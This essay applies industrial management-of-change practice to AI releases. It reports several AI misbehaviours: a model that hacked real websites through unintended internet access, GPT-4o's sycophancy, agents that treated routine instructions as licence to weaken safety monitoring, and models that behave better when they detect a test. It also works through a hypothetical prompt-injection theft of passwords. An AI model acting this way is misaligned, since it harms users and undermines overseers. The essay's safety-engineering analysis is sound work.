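The monitoring therefore depends on an assumption about the model, just as the relief valve on the heated vessel depended on an assumption about how much of the oil would boil. A new model that reasons better without writing its reasoning down could make the monitoring inadequate even if every monitor still worked as designed. As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. A reviewer of a later model would therefore know to check Claim 1 first.

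Other Anthropic reports contain more of what a design basis needs. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued in the pilot report that its assessment also covered future models within a stated scope. Anthropic's later report on Claude Mythos Preview has a section on observations that could change the assessment, which helps a later reviewer decide when to reopen it.

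The limits themselves are less satisfactory. Most of the claims use words like "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", which are hard to add up over a series of releases. Anthropic has also revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons since its previous report. Mowshowitz thinks that under the new wording on biological weapons, the only test is whether a model could substitute for scarce human expertise. He expects any leading developer to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

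There can be good reasons to change a threshold, but a reviewer who judges each release against the latest threshold has a version of the terminal's problem, because the limit can move along with the product. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which contains the thresholds, at least has a changelog going back to the first version in September 2023, so a reviewer can start there when comparing today's limits with the original ones.

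### The case that there is none

A fair objection is that no document can serve as a design basis for a general-purpose model. Engineers choose a relief valve's capacity before anyone builds the vessel, whereas AI developers find out what a model can do after training it. Anthropic lists as one limitation of its August assessment that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

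*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. A limit written as a test score is of little use if the test can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one.

The uses are open-ended too. The same assistant may help one customer with a tax return and another with control software for a pump. A HAZOP team can work out the consequences of "more flow" because it knows where the pipe goes, but an assistant's developer often doesn't know how the output will be used. Customers can also extend what the product does by connecting a new tool or writing better instructions, without the developer changing anything.

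This is a strong argument against writing a design basis for the model alone, but a weaker argument against writing one for the product, because a site can set limits on its feed without knowing everything about it. For example, a limit on water content at the Avon refinery would have applied to every delivery of crude.

### Limits on where the product works and what it may do

Makers of automated vehicles limit the conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself instead of trying to describe every journey. SAE International, which sets engineering standards for vehicles, defines an operational design domain as the conditions under which a driving system is specifically designed to function. A driverless taxi might be restricted to the mapped streets of one city, to speeds below a certain limit and to weather without snow. If snow starts falling, the taxi has left its domain and has to stop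 somewhere safe.

In 2023 Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security company Trail of Bits, proposed the same approach for AI in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. Khlaaf argued that a general model has too many possible applications for anyone to assess its risks properly without a defined operating envelope, and that developers should define specific domains and assess the system in each. This suits an agent that handles refunds for an airline. But a company that sells a general assistant would have to turn away many of its customers or admit that much of their use is outside any domain it has assessed.

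Later work on safety cases suggests another way to draw the boundary. *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several arguments a developer might make, including that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one even if the model tried to cause it, and that the model would not try. An argument from safeguards can rest largely on what the agent is allowed to do and what would block it, whatever the customer wants it for. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) proposes connecting the claims in a safety case to measurements, so that new data can show which claims need revising.

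As an invented example, a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. Every evening an employee checks the day's payments, at two minutes each, and has two hours for the job. The bank can recall a payment for 24 hours. The design basis could be this short:

| Bound | Safeguard that depends on it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No payment above £200 without approval | A manager's approval | The company can absorb a loss of £200 |
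| No more than 60 payments a day | The evening check | 60 × 2 minutes = 2 hours |
| Payments only through this bank | The recall | The company cannot reverse other kinds of payment |
| The agent cannot edit the payment log | The evening check | The employee sees only what is in the log |

Now the company switches to a faster model, and staff start sending the agent more invoices. The agent now makes 150 payments a day, all under £200. Checking every payment would take five hours, so 90 payments, worth up to £18,000 in total, go unchecked each day. Nobody has changed the agent's permissions, so without the second row, a reviewer comparing them before and after would find no difference.

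Writing that table didn't require predicting everything the model could do. But the last row still depends on the model's ability, because software controls who can edit the log, and a model that is good enough at finding software flaws might get around those controls. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes them as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. A design basis built on permissions therefore also needs a few assumptions about the model's ability, which have to be checked whenever the model changes.

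The permissions need checking too. Mowshowitz describes an Anthropic evaluation in which the AI had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times, including three incidents in which it hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only during a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. As at Millstone, the system was not operating the way the people in charge believed. An engineer can easily test a rule about internet access by trying to reach an outside website from inside the evaluation, but there is no comparable test for whether a model will use good judgment.

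### Medical software, which has a baseline

A baseline is much easier to define when a product has one job. A program that looks for wrist fractures, for example, marks possible breaks on X-rays, and its maker can measure how many it misses. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews such a device for a stated intended use.

Since December 2022, American law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what effects they could have. Once the plan is authorised, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Retraining the fracture program on images from two new scanners could be one such change. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes to a learning system do not count as substantial modifications if the provider set them out in its original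 assessment.

The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. It asks the maker to compare the device after each change with the unmodified version, and to discuss how the changes affect one another and what their collective impact is. OSHA's management-of-change paragraph requires neither the comparison nor the discussion. The FDA can ask for both because the list of changes is finite and known in advance. The developer of a general model could list the tools it plans to add next year, but not the abilities next year's model will have.

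Medical devices also show how a baseline can creep. Many reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally marketed, known as the predicate. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device. Suppose the original fracture program misses 6% of fractures, and reviewers accept any successor that misses up to two percentage points more than its predicate. After five successors, the program on sale could miss 16% of fractures, even though each one met the reviewers' standard.

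Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip*, traced a hip implant recalled in 2010 through a family tree of 95 devices. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) similarly traced AI devices cleared by the 510(k) route and found that more than a third descended from devices that did not use AI. When a device has a long or surprising ancestry, a doctor may learn very little about it from the evidence for the earliest device. Such an ancestry does not prove that devices got worse, since makers usually try to improve on the previous one.

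When Congress authorised change control plans, it blocked one way this drift can happen. A later device may be compared only with the version the FDA originally cleared or approved, before any changes made under the plan. The maker can keep updating the fracture program, but a competitor cannot use an updated version as the comparison for its own device.

### How soon a risk report goes out of date

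AI developers have no such frozen version, so the age of the latest risk report matters. Anthropic committed to publishing one every three to six months, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The August report described the situation on 15 July, so its information was about a month old when Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) covered its publication. If the next report followed six months later, that information would be about seven months old by then. A process hazard analysis can be up to five years old, but a refinery does not replace its main process several times in that period, as AI developers do with their models.

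The previous report, from February, covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR (2026) pointed out in an updated review that spring that it therefore did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had to write a separate risk report for that model.

In August Anthropic also assessed Model 2, an internal model it did not plan to release. If a report covers a stronger model than any on sale, later products may still fall within what it assessed. Model 2's lead was small on Anthropic's general capability index. Mowshowitz reports it as 1.5 points, or about a month of progress, though this may be an underestimate. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

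METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with the August report that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold "at the time". METR was therefore objecting to what Anthropic had concluded about July, not finding that the report had expired. An up-to-date report with the same reasoning could have had the same fault.

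The threshold concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal view, explains that Anthropic counts the threshold as met when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. This kind of limit suits a design basis well because the earlier rate stays fixed however fast the company's progress becomes.

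In the public report, Anthropic said the speed-up was less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

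For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had the risk report as well as benchmark results for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff, which Anthropic provided. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight. A reviewer who has only the report can test its logic but cannot check whether it matches what the company is doing.

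Most of METR's team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports a main benchmark estimate of 1.9, but the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about task difficulty. METR's comparison also differs slightly from the one in Anthropic's policy, which refers to overall progress and to the fastest sustained earlier rate. Progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, so METR's baseline may be lower than the policy's, which would make the speed-up look larger.

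Cotra nevertheless concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. On 10 November, 118 days after the report's coverage date, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models, so the declaration does not settle whether the July models had crossed the threshold.

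Outsiders cannot settle the question either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic's own reviewers can still use the full report as a baseline, much as American chemical plants keep their hazard analyses on site. But the full report has to be sound, and the earlier February report was not. METR (2026) agreed with its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but found its evidence inadequate. Part of the support for that conclusion came later, from METR's own tests and from the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A few uneventful months are weak evidence of safety, as an uneventful record was for the Nimrod, and they provide little evidence about a more capable successor.

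How long a conclusion holds depends on its margin below the limit as well as its date. A finding of 1.2 against a limit of 2 might hold for several releases, but one just below 2 could already be wrong, or become wrong by the next release. Published estimates were changing quickly. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the figure went from "at least" 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 system card to about 1.9 six weeks later, partly because METR could count unreleased models. If Anthropic had published its central estimate beside the limit in August, readers could have seen that almost no margin remained.

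## How far cumulative-change checks would work for AI product releases

With a published limit and margin, a reviewer can judge how close one release comes to trouble. The checks that chemical plants use on accumulated change would also work for a series of AI releases if five premises hold:

1. Changes to an AI product interact, so a set of them can be unsafe even if each is acceptable.
2. Somebody can list the changes.
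3. There is a baseline to compare the product with.
4. A review can foresee the combined effect, or tests can measure it.
5. Somebody can refuse a release or reverse it.

Even plants do not always meet these conditions. Nobody at Clairton listed valve washing as a change, and Millstone had departed from its baseline for years. So if AI products meet the conditions only partly, the case for borrowing the checks is weaker but not defeated.

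### GPT-4o: changes that looked good separately

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. A week later the company published a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI adjusts its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Staff test many small adjustments separately, combine them into one model, and test that model before launch. The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and newer data, among others, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down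 buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse, since people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

OpenAI called this an early assessment. It does not describe retraining the model with each change left out in turn, which would have tested the explanation directly. The interaction is plausible, but without those results nobody outside the company can tell how much each change contributed.

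OpenAI had tested the combined model, which is more than most management-of-change reviews do. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI had to choose between the good results and the testers' unease, and it decided to launch the update.

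The user trial was probably a weaker check than it seemed. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had begun using for training with this update. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well in a trial that counts them. The alarm had a similar fault after an engineer rewired it to the trip's sensor, because it too was no longer independent of what it was meant to check.

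By Sunday 27 April, early use had shown a problem with the model. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to try some updates on volunteers before release. It also promised to treat problems such as deception or unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgment.

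### Two later post-mortems

Developers of coding agents have since described similar interactions between changes. These cases concern the quality of the agents' work, so they don't show that such interactions are dangerous.

In autumn 2025, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team investigated and blamed a combination of shifts in behaviour and smaller faults, with no single large cause. For example, the software replaced a conversation with a summary when it grew too long. More sessions were reaching that point, and the agent did worse with each summary. The agent also sometimes deleted and re-created a file after failing to edit it, which can lose work if something interrupts it halfway.

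Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces complaints about its coding agent to three changes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten waiting times. On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it at every later turn, so the agent kept losing track of why it was doing things. On 16 April, the company added an instruction to keep messages short, which, combined with other instruction changes, made the agent's coding worse.

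Each change affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a general decline. At first, staff could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation. A separate change to how the product displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most sessions, so the people testing the product missed it.

### A coding assistant gains five permissions

A hypothetical example shows how such interactions could become dangerous. At first, a company's coding assistant reads the company's code and suggests changes in sessions of up to 20 minutes, and the user approves every command it runs. The developer then makes five releases over ten weeks, in the order shown.

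| Release | Why the reviewer approved it | Release that removes this limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions can last eight hours | The assistant only suggests changes, so nothing happens while the user is away | File writing |
| The assistant can write files | It reads only the company's own code, so no outsider can influence what it writes | Web access |
| It can read stored copies of web pages | It cannot send anything out, so a malicious page cannot make it leak data | Email connection |
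| It can send email | The user approves every command, including the one that sends a message | Automatic approval |
| It can run commands without approval | Sessions last 20 minutes, so the user is at the screen and can stop it | Longer sessions |

One night, five hours into a session, the assistant reads a page containing hidden instructions. A model can mistake such text for a request from its user. The assistant saves a small program, runs it to collect the company's passwords, and emails them to an address on the page. If any one of the five releases had been missing, the attack would have failed or the user would have had a chance to stop it.

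Every argument in the table was true when it was written, except the one for automatic approval. The reviewer who made that argument used an old description of the product; sessions had lasted eight hours since the first release. An up-to-date baseline would have exposed that mistake, but only at the last release. Indexing each approval by the limits it relied on could have let the developer catch the problem at the second release, when file writing removed the reason for allowing long sessions.

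*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents that are each unable to reach a forbidden capability may reach it together. In the smallest case, the forbidden capability requires two harmless ones. A diagram in which each arrow leads from one capability to another cannot represent this, because no single arrow can show that both are needed. The proof establishes that separate approvals cannot guarantee safety, but does not measure how often they fail. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) also concludes that safe individual agents do not guarantee a safe system.

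### Listing the changes

Software developers can reconstruct a product's history in more detail than most refineries can, because their tools log nearly every change to the code. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) used such logs to study the harnesses of five coding agents. A harness is the software around the model that gives it instructions, runs its tools and manages its memory.

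The difficulty is the number of releases. The five harnesses averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, compared with 0.8 for VS Code, a widely used code editor. Codex had 518 releases in 293 days, or 40 in a little over three weeks. Forty changes make 780 pairs, and at ten minutes a pair, discussing them would take a team 130 hours. By then Codex would be well into its next 40 releases. Checking only pairs would still not be enough, because the theft of the passwords required five changes.

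Most releases are small, and few give an agent more freedom to act. About 30% of the code changes in the study were bug fixes. A developer could therefore reasonably limit the detailed record to changes in permissions, tools, memory, session length and monitoring. But somebody still has to sort the changes correctly, and Anthropic's bug came from a change that looked like a minor efficiency measure.

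Some changes never appear in the developer's log. Tibo reports that Codex users were connecting more outside tools over time. The owner of such a tool can change it without telling the agent's developer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no standard way to list what an AI system depends on, though others have proposed an "AI bill of materials". An agent can also change its own surroundings. In October 2026 OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, a change that no release review would detect.

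### A baseline that still runs

All the documents that might serve as a baseline have gaps (see the discussion of design bases). A developer can partly make up for this by keeping an old version of the software and running it again.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues did this with Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. They installed 35 successive releases of the harness, connected each to the same model, and gave each the same 50 programming problems twice, for a total of 3,500 runs. The later releases used nearly twice as much computation as the early ones, with no statistically significant improvement in the number of problems solved. The model was the same throughout, although users often blame the model when an agent gets worse. With only 50 problems, the study could have missed a small improvement, and using more computation is not a safety problem. The study still measured accumulated change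 in an AI product. A refinery could not make the equivalent measurement, because it would have to rebuild its 1995 plant beside the current one.

The FDA asks makers of AI medical devices to test each modified version against both the previous version and the original, so they can see the latest change and the total change separately.

General AI developers have no such convention. Ziosi and colleagues report that some compare a new model with their own previous one, while others compare it with competitors' models. They warn that shifting baselines could let total risk rise unnoticed. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind's framework formally allows the company to justify a release on the basis of a marginal increase in risk relative to competitors. If two companies each accept slightly more risk than the other, neither has a fixed limit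 on risk.

Comparing a release with an old version can reveal changes only in properties that somebody knows how to test. Running the original coding assistant beside the latest one would show that the new one solves more problems, but it would reveal the missing safeguards only if the tests included a malicious web page.

### Foreseeing the effect, or measuring it

The biggest advantage of AI products is that a developer can automatically test the whole product, in the combination it plans to release, without first working out which changes interact. The operator of a petrol terminal couldn't safely do the same, because that would mean overfilling a tank thousands of times to measure how often fuel spills.

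If a test shows a problem, the developer can look for the cause by removing one change at a time. For 40 changes, that means 40 more tests, instead of 780 to test every pair. Anthropic did this with individual lines of Claude Code's instructions. Its original tests had shown no decline in several weeks, but one test in a broader set showed a 3% drop when the model had to keep its messages short. Removing a line of instructions is easy, but removing a change to training means training a new model for each test. The method can also miss the cause when two changes each produce the same harm, because removing one leaves the other in place.

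Ordinary software tests are not enough to catch declines in quality. Every decline that Ben Sghaier and colleagues documented had passed the project's automated checks, which tested for broken code but did not measure how well the agent worked. GPT-4o passed its tests because none of them measured sycophancy.

Rare failures need very large tests. Suppose the coding assistant obeys the hidden instructions on one malicious page in 1,000. The chance that a test with 50 such pages finds nothing is:

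0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

With 3,000 pages, the chance falls to about 5%. Running software that many times is feasible, but the developer has to repeat the runs for each kind of failure and each important release.

The combination a developer tests may also differ from the one people use. Developers often release a change behind a feature flag, a switch that turns it on for some users. During its investigation, the Codex team removed more than 60 flags and planned to remove 80 more. If each of those 80 could be on or off independently, the product would have more than 10²⁴ versions. Most would never occur, but users with different settings and tools may run combinations that nobody has tested. Both OpenAI and Anthropic responded to their coding agents' problems by moving more of their own staff to the version customers use.

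Unlike a level switch, an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in normal use. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, point out that evaluators cannot verify that whatever produces safe behaviour in tests will also produce it after release. Repeating a test more often does not help if the model behaves differently in every test than it does in normal use.

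For these reasons, measurement cannot fully replace foresight. A team that read the five approvals for the coding assistant could see the danger in an afternoon without running any tests, and would then know to test the assistant with malicious pages. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) contains 157 test scenarios suited to this. Each puts an agent in a simulated corporate setting for a chain of typically 1 to 20 exchanges, because a series of requests can lead an agent to do something that a single request would not. The scenarios test for effects that build up within one conversation, but a developer could run them on every release and compare the results.

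### Refusing or reversing a release

Anthropic reversed or repaired its three changes to Claude Code after 34, 15 and 4 days, and OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o update within about five days of starting to release it. By contrast, a refinery that discovers an undersized relief valve may need to shut down to replace it.

Rollback limits how long a fault lasts, but it does not undo the fault's effects. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and restoring the old model did not change the advice the new one had given. The coding assistant's developer cannot recall an email full of passwords. Rollback therefore becomes a less useful safeguard as agents gain more permission to act. Developers also cannot roll back models whose weights people have already downloaded.

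When changes have accumulated, it may not be clear how many to reverse. Reversing any one of the four changes to the petrol tank, for example, would have brought it only just within its limit. A developer that reversed only automatic approval would stop the theft of the passwords. But its product would still combine an eight-hour session, outside text and email, and would rely on a user who may approve commands without reading them. Reversing all five releases would restore the original safeguards, but would also remove features that customers use and any security fixes made since.

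Refusing a release in advance avoids these problems, but the reviewer needs a limit and the authority to enforce it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every company below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could verify. OpenAI overruled the testers who had doubts about GPT-4o. Barkett and colleagues recommend that each stage of a release require positive evidence of safety, and that the people who can stop it be independent of those who want to ship it. Without the requirement for positive evidence, a tester has to prove that a model is unsafe, which is hard when all they have is a feeling that something is slightly off.

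### Four practices that developers could borrow

A register of changes would be the easiest to introduce. It would list changes to the model, instructions, tools, permissions and monitoring in one place, along with the limits that each approval relied on. Developers already log most of these changes, but not always in a form that people can review. Anthropic says it has built new tools to make changes to instructions easier to audit, and OpenAI admitted that its release notes for GPT-4o had too little information. Neither company's post-mortem mentions recording the limits that reviewers relied on. For the coding assistant, recording them would have added one sentence to each of five approvals.

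Temporary permissions need an end date that software enforces, a named owner and a reason. Expiry is easier to enforce in an AI product than in a plant, because an agent whose permission expires can usually stop and ask. OpenAI's rule that an agent's scope should end unless the user renews it already covers expiry within a single task. Developers seem less strict about their own temporary switches, since the Codex team could remove more than 60 flags once somebody looked. An end date would not help much if users can renew a permission with one click, because each renewal, like each weekly extension of a bypass in a plant, would nearly always look acceptable.

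A developer can repeat a full hazard analysis only if it has already done one. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reviewed frontier AI companies' safety frameworks and found no detailed description of a structured method for identifying hazards. The companies may do more internally, but a risk report on a few catastrophic dangers does not cover everything that could go wrong with a coding assistant. The team doing the analysis would also need a fixed version of the product. A HAZOP team works from a frozen drawing, whereas Codex would have about 50 releases during a month-long study. The team could study one frozen version, then use the register to check what had changed in the meantime.

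A creeping-change workshop needs only a day, a list of prompts, and people who know how the product behaves in use. Developers have such people, including testers, support staff and engineers who handle incidents. The prompts might cover which approvals users click through without reading, which temporary switches are still on, and which alerts staff ignore. The closest example in the post-mortems is the squad that spent a week proposing explanations for Codex's decline and testing them one by one. That exercise was a response to complaints, whereas a workshop should happen before anyone complains. A workshop might have given GPT-4o's testers more time to work out what felt wrong.

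E.ON's version of the workshop would miss the coding assistant's cumulative change because it excludes any change that has already been reviewed. An AI developer would need to include approved changes in the discussion and meet more often than every five years. Four times a year would be a reasonable start for a product that changes weekly, with an extra meeting whenever the developer replaces the model or lets the agent do something without approval.

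### Research on safety engineering for AI

Several researchers have tried to apply these methods to AI, but few have tested them on a product over time. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) found that AI companies' safety policies generally did not build on established risk management literature. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) includes HAZOP among the strategies that could protect systems built on language models.

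Mylius went further and used STPA, a method based on Leveson's view of safety as a problem of control. The analyst lists the actions that keep a system safe, then asks how each could cause harm if someone omits it, does it at the wrong time or does it when it is not appropriate. For the coding assistant, one such action is approving a command, which gives no protection if the user is asleep or approves everything. Mylius applied the method to a published sketch of a safety case and found that it could identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss. This is encouraging, but a sketch is much simpler than a product with hundreds of releases.

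The work involved may put developers off. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, say that developers of machine-learning products rarely adopt hazard analysis, which is slow and depends on experienced specialists. They propose using language models to do part of an STPA study, with people overseeing the critical steps. That could make frequent repeats practical. But if the same model helped to build the product and analyse its hazards, it might overlook the same things both times. Anthropic found that its newer model, Opus 4.7, detected the bug that had cleared old reasoning when given enough surrounding code, while Opus 4.6 did not. So a developer could learn something by repeating an old review with a better model, even if the product had not changed.

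Safety cases have attracted more disagreement. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers use the term without following enough of the practice. In established industries, engineers develop a safety case from the start of design and maintain it until the system is retired. They point out that aircraft are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, not because they don't crash in tests. AI safety cases are mostly arguments that a finished model is safe to release because tests have found nothing wrong.

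Some critics doubt that safety cases are the right tool. Feakins and colleagues discuss Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks safety cases make people reason worse and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. They also discuss Bowen and colleagues, who worry that testing can stop once a developer has one compelling argument. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence throughout a system's life, and that testing continues after release. That is a good answer in principle, but the Nimrod had a formal safety case too, and the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. For accumulated change, the most important part of a safety case is its upkeep, which is also the easiest part for a company under pressure to neglect. Of the companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, only Meta committed to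 looking for new kinds of risk after release.

Barkett and colleagues apply Vaughan's normalization of deviance to the companies themselves. They identify four mechanisms: pressure to ship, reassurance from past success, divisions within a company that stop warnings from reaching decision-makers, and oversight that loses its independence. One of their historical cases is MCAS, the software that repeatedly pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft before they crashed in 2018 and 2019. MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. Boeing then gave it more authority and made it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. MCAS resembles the coding assistant more closely than the shuttle does, because a series of approvals gave software more power to act while weakening a check on it.

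The paper acknowledges limits to its argument. Full evidence of normalization appears only after a disaster. A safety researcher's resignation or a rewritten safety policy may reflect either drift or learning. Engineers can inspect a worn seal, but they often cannot tell whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or ordinary variation. AI companies also employ many people who study these dangers, to a greater extent than NASA and Boeing did.

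One way to distinguish drift from learning is to compare the dates of policy revisions with other events. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information, and if it is drifting, they should follow moves by competitors. Researchers could do this now from public documents, without waiting for an accident. The main difficulty is that a competitor's new model often brings new safety information, so many revisions would fit both explanations. Checking whether each revision tightened or loosened a limit would help, since new evidence of danger is a poor reason to loosen one.
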